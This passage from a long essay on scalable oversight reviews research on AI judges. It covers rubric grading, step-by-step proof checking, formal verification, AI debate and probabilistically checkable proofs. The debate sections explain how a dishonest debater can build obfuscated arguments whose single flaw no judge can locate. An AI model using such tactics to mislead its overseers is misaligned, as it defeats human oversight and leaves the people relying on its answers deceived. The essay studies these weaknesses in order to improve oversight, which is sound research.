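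GPT-4o gave all three judgments an 8 for style. That was within a point of the committee's marks for the GPT-4.1 and Claude judgments, but the committee gave Bielik's a 3. The close matches may show only that two of the judgments deserved roughly the mark GPT-4o would have given anyway. The judgments were also superficially persuasive, and Karp and colleagues report that even the committee at first had the impression that they were legally valid.

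GPT-4o graded poorly even with the correct analysis, probably because the criteria didn't reduce grading to matching answers against that analysis. To mark the use of legal provisions out of 30, it still had to compare two lines of legal argument and decide how much each difference mattered. A criterion that named the central legal issue and the article governing it might have been much easier to check, but the researchers did not test one.

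This result comes from one examination with three scripts, and the judge was a 2024 model that marked all the criteria in a single call. A newer judge might do much better. But the same model had found dates and fees in this area of law with about 97% accuracy, so unfamiliarity with the language and the kind of document can't explain most of the failure.

### Splitting a hard criterion again

Proponents of rubrics could reply that a criterion as hard as the original task needs further splitting. Shen and colleagues automate this process in Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which works as follows:

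1. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that overlap with existing ones, and criteria that favour a weaker model's response (Llama 3 8B) over a stronger model's (GPT-4o).
4. The splitting and filtering repeat until the filter has rejected 15 proposals.

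On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria per task grew from 7.4 to about 20 by the third round, then levelled off. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the better response with different criteria, all of which it wrote itself. PPE is a large set of human preferences.

| Criteria | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the task and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
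| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |

Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came before any splitting, when the model saw sample responses. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, or about 11 of the 350 pairs. The 6.5-point gain on PPE is more convincing because that set has about 10,200 pairs. With Llama 3.1 405B as both author and judge, splitting and filtering added 5.1 points on JudgeBench and 2.3 on PPE.

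Running the loop longer did not steadily improve accuracy. With equal weights, JudgeBench accuracy was 68.6% when the loop stopped after 5 rejected proposals, 67.4% after 10, 70.0% after 15 and 66.3% after 20. With only 350 pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The source of the sample responses mattered much more. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy with equal weights fell to 57.4%, barely above the 55.6% it achieved with no rubric. Weights that correct for overlap between criteria raised this to 62.3%, still 11 points below the result with samples from both models. The method therefore seems to depend on good answers from another capable model.

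Sun and colleagues reran the method on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and got 57.6% accuracy, slightly below the 59.0% for criteria that the judge wrote without the loop. With the loop, accuracy was about 11 points higher on chat, but about 8 points lower on science and mathematics and 5 points lower on code. Splitting may help more when quality consists of many visible features than when it depends on whether an answer is right. This was a single rerun by the developers of a competing method, so the result needs confirmation.

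Splitting can also produce criteria that are useless to a judge. Malaquias Junior and colleagues generated 12,920 criteria using Shen and colleagues' prompt without the loop. They removed 34.9%, mostly because all the models passed or all failed, the judge favoured a poor model over the best ones, or the same judge gave a different verdict when it repeated the check.

The loop splits a criterion when too many responses meet it, not when the judge can't decide it reliably, so it wasn't designed to make checks easier. If a judge with no medical knowledge passes two of eight responses on "the diagnosis is correct", the loop doesn't split that criterion, even if both diagnoses are wrong. The filter also poses a problem for oversight, because it assumes that the stronger model's response is better and could therefore remove a criterion that catches a mistake only stronger models make.

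A person could split the diagnosis criterion into "the disease explains the patient's tiredness", "it fits the blood results" and "no other disease explains the findings better". A judge with a textbook could probably check the first two, but checking the third means ruling out every other disease, which covers much of medicine. A wrong diagnosis can pass without the third criterion, so the rubric has to include it and still contains most of the original difficulty.

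Splitting a judgment into criteria works when easy checks are enough to establish that the answer is correct. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but a judge can quickly confirm a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime. A proof may offer a similar advantage if a judge can check each step without having to find the proof.

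## Can a long argument be checked one step at a time?

A formal proof is the clearest example of an argument that can be checked one step at a time. It is correct if every line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so a checker can go through the lines in order without knowing what comes later.

Ordinary arguments are less tidy. Their authors leave assumptions unstated, skip cases and use one phrase in two senses, so a step may be sound only in context. Suppose an engineer wants to shut down three servers together for an hour of maintenance tonight, and argues as follows:

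1. According to the log, server A is idle only at 1 a.m., server B only at 2 a.m. and server C only at 3 a.m., so the servers have an idle hour.
2. The servers have an idle hour, and shutting them down then interrupts nobody, so the engineer can shut down all three together without interrupting anybody.

A judge who has the log can pass the first step, because each server has an idle hour. A second judge, who sees only the second step, can pass that too. But there is no hour when all three servers are idle. The flaw lies between the steps, where "the servers have an idle hour" changes from meaning one hour each to meaning a single shared hour. If the engineer had written "each server has an idle hour, possibly a different one", the second judge could have rejected the conclusion.

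### Judges who see one step

The research group Ought (2020) tried this kind of judging with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. Either way, the expert built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case.

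Judges worked on one step at a time, without access to the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if their combined estimates were high enough on every step.

Judges were 55% accurate when they saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotes, and 69% when the case also had subclaims and ran to about four steps. In the last condition, they accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

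Even these modest figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data. Two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55% in the last condition. Ought also says that the results don't establish a difference between the cases with subclaims and those without. No judge saw all the subclaims and quotes together, so the experiment can't show whether splitting the case was better than reading it whole.

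Ought's diagnosis of the errors is more useful than the scores. Under one of the other rules, nine false claims passed. The judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and a single step was too complex in eight, mostly the same ones. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing connection, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the expert couldn't quote something the review didn't contain.

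In other cases, the necessary context was spread through the review. Quotes calling a group of activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to show they were in high school, but details elsewhere, such as one being a college graduate, showed they were older. Ought suggests smaller steps, larger trees of subclaims, and rebuttals that can make their own claims. Smaller steps should help with complexity, but they could make scattered context harder to supply.

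### Finding the wrong step in a proof

Researchers have built several tests of step-by-step checking from mathematics, which has clearer standards than film reviews. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a model reads a problem and a solution in numbered steps, then names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. A later review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), counts 3,400 such cases. The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether a later step is correct if it follows logically from a false one. The researchers therefore could not treat every step's correctness as purely local.

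Identifying the step that contains an error doesn't prove that a model understood the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that identified the incorrect step in a solution to a handshake problem, then gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, marking a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

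The figures below are balanced accuracy. A judge that never reports an error gets 50% in every column.

| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.2% | 83.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
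| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

All seven judges score higher on whole solutions than on steps, but the solution scores also come from step-by-step judging. Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as failed if the judge failed any of its steps, so a judge that flags the wrong step in a bad solution still rejects the solution correctly.

The weaker judges did badly because they passed nearly every step. The judges' ranking also roughly follows how well they solve such problems themselves, which makes it less likely that a weak judge can check steps it couldn't have written. Pandit and colleagues found that when models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they labelled correctly was usually higher than the share they had got right. This is only slightly encouraging, because a judge can match the share it got right by passing every step. If 60% of the steps are right,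 it labels 60% of them correctly.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the human labels may no longer be good enough to measure the best models. Huang, Tang and colleagues, in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025), looked at proofs from another set, IMO-GradingBench, that experts had marked as correct but models had rejected. Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error in 8 of its 10 cases. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were nonsense. Better labels would therefore probably widen the gap between strong and weak judges.

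Pandit and colleagues compared asking a judge directly for the first wrong step with asking for a verdict on every step and working out the first error from those verdicts. The second method raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 70.6% to 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 66.1%. But it lowered the scores of 11 of 23 judges, most of them weaker models, on a stricter measure that penalises a judge for doing well only on correct solutions or only on flawed ones.

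Going step by step can also make a judge too severe. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested three prompts on Olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Under the prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted hardly any flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that the judges saw an apparent problem in one step and missed the parts of the proof that resolved it. The prompt was also stricter in general, so checking step by step may not fully explain the rejections.

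### With a marking scheme, a reference proof or neither

Competition graders usually have a marking scheme, which is a rubric for one problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a marking scheme helps. Experts graded 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, and six judges graded the same proofs with a marking scheme, a reference proof, both or neither. The table gives the judges' average error in points.

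| Judge | Both | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The scheme helped far more than the reference proof, and for every judge except o3 it worked better alone than with the proof. With neither document, DeepSeek-R1's average error was 1.16 points larger than o3's, but with the scheme alone it was only 0.23 points larger. For GPT-4o, the difference from o3 fell from 1.32 to 0.76. This is good evidence that a rubric can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger judges. However, each judge still gave one mark for the whole proof, so these results don't show whether checking each criterion separately would help.

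Much of the work was done beforehand, when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Each scheme lists the key steps of a proof and the points each is worth. For a problem about the roots of a polynomial, one scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later stages. It also caps the mark at 5 if the proof of the central lemma is flawed, so the mark is not always the sum of the points for each step.

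The human graders had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks were further from the experts'. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having the graders' standard rather than from the mathematics being easier to check.

They also tried splitting the grading itself into two stages: the judge first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, then gives a mark. This lowered o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. The weaker judge, o4-mini, gained from the extra structure, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in Hard2Verify.

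More recent results are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six competition problems, making 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. With both a grading scheme and a reference proof, every model stayed below 0.70 under ordinary prompting, and with neither, the best model reached 0.53. Providing both documents raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the documents, often because the models failed to follow the reference proof and invented claims.

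The candidates in this test were edited versions of the reference, so their close match to it may have made a judge more likely to accept them. Ospanov and colleagues also point out that organisers write a marking scheme for a competition, but nobody has one for a new theorem. The judge would have to work without a reference or a marking scheme where oversight matters most.

Models seem to be better at judging whether a proof is correct than at assigning it a mark. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably flag incorrect proofs but are poor at deciding how much partial credit to give. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models match frontier models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost.

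Naik and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B reaches 76.6% balanced accuracy on this task, about 11 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87.7%. To close the gap, they split the work by type of fault instead of by step. Seven calls use specialised prompts to check for problems such as misused theorems or steps that don't follow, and five more use a general grading prompt. Every call covers the whole proof, and the proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models.

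An AI coding agent developed these prompts using proofs with known labels, but the prompts don't contain the solution to any particular problem. This is an unusual case of a weaker judge matching stronger ones without being given the answer. But the frontier models didn't get the same set of prompts, and they might have outperformed the weaker judge again if they had.

### What a step-checker needs to know

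To check one step of an informal proof, a judge needs the definitions and assumptions that apply there and exact statements of the earlier results that the step uses. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model supply this context by rewriting the proof into parts, each with explicit premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each part separately, assuming that the results that part relies on are correct, and a final call combines the reports into a verdict.

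One of their examples has the same kind of flaw as the server argument. An early part of a proof shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof puts the earlier result next to the step that uses it, so a judge can see the difference without reading anything else.

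The rewriting method improved results on two sets of research mathematics and one set of competition problems. On 16 research proofs with 24 known errors, a single run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proofs. The difference was only about three errors, and precision was almost the same. On the competition problems in Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the method found a similar share of errors to reading the original proofs but raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

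Splitting alone doesn't explain these gains. Barkallah and colleagues got worse results than with the full method when they checked the original steps one at a time, either in isolation or with the full solution as context. When a model judged the whole rewritten proof in a single call, it still did better than with the original proof. Stating the premises clearly seems to help even when the checking isn't split into steps.

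Finding the premises for each step can cancel out much of the reading saved by checking steps separately. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a model receives the question, the entire solution so far and the next step, and picks out which earlier steps the next one depends on. For a 40-step solution, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps in total, compared with 40 for reading the solution once. If each step depends on three earlier ones, checking them all adds at most 160 more.

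A model that rewrites the proof in one pass avoids most of this repetition, but it has to follow the whole argument, which the split was supposed to spare the judge from doing. It can also get the premises wrong. If it changed "each server has an idle hour" to "all three servers are idle at the same hour" only where the second step uses the claim, the bad step would look sound. Naik and colleagues saw judges make a related mistake when they invented a missing justification instead of reporting the gap. Barkallah and colleagues reduce the risk by having a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences, but this requires reading the whole proof again.

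Smaller checks can still be worthwhile. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) finds that models detect errors better when given each step with only its premises, because irrelevant text distracts them. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* derives a stricter condition for a judge with a fixed amount of effort. If the judge divides that effort equally among n local checks, splitting can give a better guarantee only if the local checks together are easier than a single check of the whole, by enough to make up for each getting 1/n of the effort.

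Huang and colleagues' method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, one ordinary reading caught about 66% of flawed proofs and accepted 92% of correct ones. Using up to seven checks, the method caught about 82% of flawed proofs but accepted 85% of correct ones. Some of the improvement comes from running more checks, but the method also did better than repeatedly checking the whole proof with similar compute.

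### When a computer checks every step

Formal verification solves the problem of context by making every dependency explicit. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) presents a way to check a long machine-generated certificate that a logical formula has no solution, using Lean, a language for formal proofs. The method splits the certificate into chunks. Each check starts from a recorded state of the checker and must end in the state from which the next check begins. Lemmas proved in Lean guarantee that if every chunk passes, the formula has no solution. At worst, a wrong recorded state causes the check to fail.

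When a proof is written formally, a weak judge can safely check the work of a much stronger author. The judge needs no insight into the proof, because checking each step correctly is enough to check the whole. The difficulty is in writing the formal version. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries don't yet cover much of modern mathematics, and that formalising research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

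A person or another model must also judge whether the formal statement means what the user asked for. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. Like the loan rubric, the specification omits something that matters, in this case that the output must contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof more carefully will not reveal the omission.

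A model that writes both the proof and the statement could also make its task easier by weakening the statement. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which splits large proofs about programs into small lemmas, therefore uses integrity checks to ensure that none of its techniques changes what the final proof establishes. These checks protect a chosen specification, but a reader who understands what the program is for still has to decide whether that specification is the right one.

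## Can a wrong argument pass every local check?

A formal checker checks every line of a proof, but a person overseeing an AI system may be unable to read a whole argument. Researchers have therefore studied what a judge can safely conclude from a few small checks.

### Dividing up the thinking

Factored cognition is the idea of breaking hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which a person can do with little knowledge of the whole problem. Its main proponents were Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a person with 100 assistants, each of whom has another 100 assistants, and so on, which gives that person more than a million assistants after three levels.

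In iterated amplification, models replace the assistants. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on these methods, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train one model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then train another to imitate a person who can hand subtasks to the first model. After they repeat this enough times, the newest model imitates a huge tree of people working on one question.

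For this to work, hard questions must break down into steps that people can follow. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano state the hypothesis that a substantial share of what a model knows can be supported by an argument whose every step a person can understand, though the argument may be very long. The model need not have reached its answer by those steps. Ought's film-review experiment was a small test of the idea with people.

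No judge can read an argument with a million steps, so someone has to choose which parts to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer in short statements, after which a human decides which system was more truthful and useful. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and a second model says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function's steps, and the second disputes one call to a software library. Their disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels down, the full argument has a million final claims, but the judge decides only one.

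In theory, a judge with limited time can use debate to decide questions whose full arguments are exponentially long. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find the faulty step.

### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics problems. To find judges who were good at reasoning but weak at physics, they required each judge to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. They changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win, for example by adding cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant.

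Barnes and Christiano found no fix for one debate tactic. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when the honest debater knew the conclusion was false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they believed such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. To defend an answer, they choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assert the claim, argue that it supports the answer, and defend each of these two statements the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or relying on enough false claims to make the answer look well supported.

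Formal logic gives an exact version. Let F be false, and let A be a statement that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. The dishonest debater argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

F follows from these two statements, but exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can split each statement again with a new 50–50 claim, which produces four statements, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds, every inference in the argument is valid and only one of its 1,024 starting statements is false, so each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

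Factoring large numbers is another example. A quick test can show that a number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find the factors of a product of two large primes. A dishonest debater can say that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

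Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is unusually hard. Their physics examples are more worrying because the honest and dishonest arguments looked much alike. But a reply under their post says that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments show that debaters ran into this problem, but they don't show how often an expert with more time would be stuck.

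### Why doubting every step doesn't help

Suppose two arguments each have 100 steps, all of them necessary. One argument has a single false step, the other is correct, and nobody knows where an error might be. An honest critic of the wrong argument can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being false, and a dishonest critic can say the same about the correct argument.

If the judge distrusts any argument that gets this criticism, both fail. If the judge demands that the critic find the error, both pass. Accepting the 1% doubt about each step doesn't solve the problem, because small doubts add up, as they do when an output must meet every criterion. If the doubts are independent, all 100 steps have only about a 37% chance of being true. In the correct physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest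 side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

Checking steps at random helps only if the judge checks most of them. Suppose the judge initially thinks the two arguments are equally likely to be right and never makes a mistake when checking a step.

| Steps checked, with no error found | Chance that the argument is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 50% |
| 10 of 100 | 47% |
| 50 of 100 | 33% |
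| 90 of 100 | 9% |

Even a perfect judge learns very little from ten successful checks, because those checks would probably have succeeded in the wrong argument too.

Barnes and Christiano would still trust two kinds of argument. One is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

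An expert who has seen hundreds of similar problems may be right to be 90% confident in an answer, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the related point that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in a form a human can judge.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer can look just like a good one unless someone expands the entire tree.

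### Estimating where the error might be

One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the full human-readable argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always succeed. But writing everything down loses much of the saving that debate was meant to provide.

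Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take another approach. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and splits the argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. A debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
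2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities produces a provisional verdict on the claim.
4. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
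5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. At the lowest level, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and later rounds count for more.

The estimator can reject the wrong 100-step argument without finding the error. It can estimate that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true, while the whole claim has a 0% chance. If the prover argues that 99% is too low for some subclaim, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, before any weighting for the round, so its average gain is zero.

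But a dishonest estimator can give the same 99% probability to each subclaim of a correct argument. An honest prover can then choose any subclaim and say that 99% is too low, but gains only 0.01. The estimator was completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so its penalty is small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require correct arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's verdict has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the verdict on the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong:

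P(wrong verdict on the claim) ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold however the errors are correlated. For an argument in which all 100 steps must be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that the claim is that most of 90 studies find that a drug works, and 60 of them do. Fifteen of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4.

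### What the theorem guarantees

Part of the main theorem is that an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting, against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable. With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. Stability therefore determines whether the reward is large enough to train on.

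The other part covers dishonest provers. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to the honest reward multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has few subclaims. This part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't get around the limit by making its argument fragile.

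The computation the estimator needs, though, includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so going from 5 to 10 multiplies it by more than 32,000. The examples with 100 subclaims illustrate the reasoning, but a real debate would have to split each claim into far fewer. Replacing one wide split with many narrow ones doesn't make a fragile argument stable. Seven rounds of two-way splits produce 128 necessary steps, and ρ^d is then 2^7, or 128.

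The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the estimator. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Training would have to find a similar estimator by other means. And the guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong.

Correct arguments still fail if they aren't stable, which is a problem for mathematical proofs because they often depend on every step. The researchers suggest that future debates could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use estimated probabilities for other claims. They leave how to train language models with the protocol to later experiments.

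According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error in its definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and fixed. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the original version online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That still seems fair, because the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on correct arguments of the same fragile form.

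### A proof that can be checked in a few places

The strongest result in favour of local checks is the PCP theorem, from theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022) introduces it with the bill for a dinner of a million people. Normally, someone has to add up every line to be sure of the total. In 1992, computer scientists proved that the bill, like any mathematical proof, can always be rewritten so that a few checks are enough. The rewritten version is called a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP).

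Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* why the rewriting is necessary. A computer can turn the question of whether a statement has a proof of a given length into a list of small conditions, each involving three bits (zeros or ones). A supposed proof of a false statement must break at least one condition, but it might break only one. In that case, checking one of the n conditions at random has a 1/n chance of finding the error, as in an obfuscated argument.

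In the rewritten form, any supposed proof of a false statement fails a fixed share of the possible checks, however long the original proof was. In one version, a verifier that reads three bits finds an error almost half the time. Ten independent checks read 30 bits and find an error about 99.9% of the time.

The original constructions of probabilistically checkable proofs use error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of information over many places. Suppose the information is two numbers, 3 and 5. The author calculates 3 + 5x for every x from 1 to 100 and records the remainder after dividing by 101. If someone changes either number, or both, at least 99 of the 100 entries change, because two different straight lines can agree in at most one place. A verifier can also read three entries and test whether they lie on the same line. A probabilistically checkable proof must also make the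 validity of the encoded argument testable, which is much harder.

The verifier doesn't have to trust whoever rewrites the proof. If the statement is false, the verifier will reject any proof of it with high probability. This is a big advantage over having a language model restate a proof in ordinary language, where a changed premise can hide the error.

### Why ordinary prose lacks this form

In ordinary prose, an author can add a false sentence without changing any other, as with the loan memo's claim that the savings will soon repay the exit fee. Repeating it in the summary and conclusion adds redundancy that doesn't help a checker find the error, because the three versions agree with each other and none is easier to refute.

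Rewriting the memo as a probabilistically checkable proof would require a rule for valid arguments that is exact enough for a computer to apply. No such rule exists for sound financial advice. Where one does exist, as in Lean, a computer can often check every line, so a judge has less need for spot checks.

Even for formal material, the rewriting was impractical for years. Quanta Magazine reports that producing one of the early proofs for a practical computation would have taken thousands of years and a hard drive the size of a planet. Later versions are small enough that cryptocurrency systems use them to verify large batches of transactions.

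### What this means for a fixed rubric

A fixed rubric applies the same checks whatever the output contains. Local checking can still work under that restriction. The verifier described in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) uses random bits to choose which places in a proof to read before it reads any of them. It doesn't need follow-up checks because the proof's format spreads errors widely and whoever wrote the proof can't predict which places it will read.

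Sudan points out that a verifier reading a small, fixed number of bits must choose them at random. Otherwise, someone could quickly try every combination of those bits until one passed. A rubric has neither of the verifier's protections, because its criteria don't change from one reading to the next and the output is ordinary prose. It also lacks the protection of a debate, in which the next question depends on the answers so far.

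Suppose an output has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and a rubric has ten criteria that each cover one of the other steps. A judge can apply the rubric perfectly any number of times and never find the error. Checking ten random steps would find it only 10% of the time, but repeating the check with new random steps would eventually find it.

Adding the criterion "every step is correct" wouldn't solve the problem of wrong arguments passing every local check, because even an expert may be unable to decide whether an obfuscated argument meets that criterion.

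Rubrics are safer when a few mistakes wouldn't change an output's conclusion. If a review relies on 60 studies out of 90, its conclusion can hold despite several mistakes, so a judge who checks a good sample of the studies learns something useful about it. But a legal argument with ten necessary steps can fail because of any one of them, so a judge who checks only some of the steps can miss the error that makes it fail.

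A developer could let the judge add criteria after reading the output, or let a critic propose them. The criteria could then respond to the specific argument, as questions do in a debate, but this would help only if the judge or critic had some idea where the error might be.

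## What do checks on the parts miss in a long text or program?

A long text can mislead without containing a false statement, and a program can fail even though each of its functions works correctly on its own. The fault then lies in how the parts fit together. For example, two distant passages may contradict each other, a story may put events in the wrong order, or one function may return hours where another expects days. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, contains a false step, even if nobody can find it.

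### Counting supported facts

Researchers who check the facts in long model outputs have studied this problem closely, because a common method of theirs judges one small claim at a time. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies. They wanted something finer than one verdict per sentence, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The procedure has three steps:

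1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

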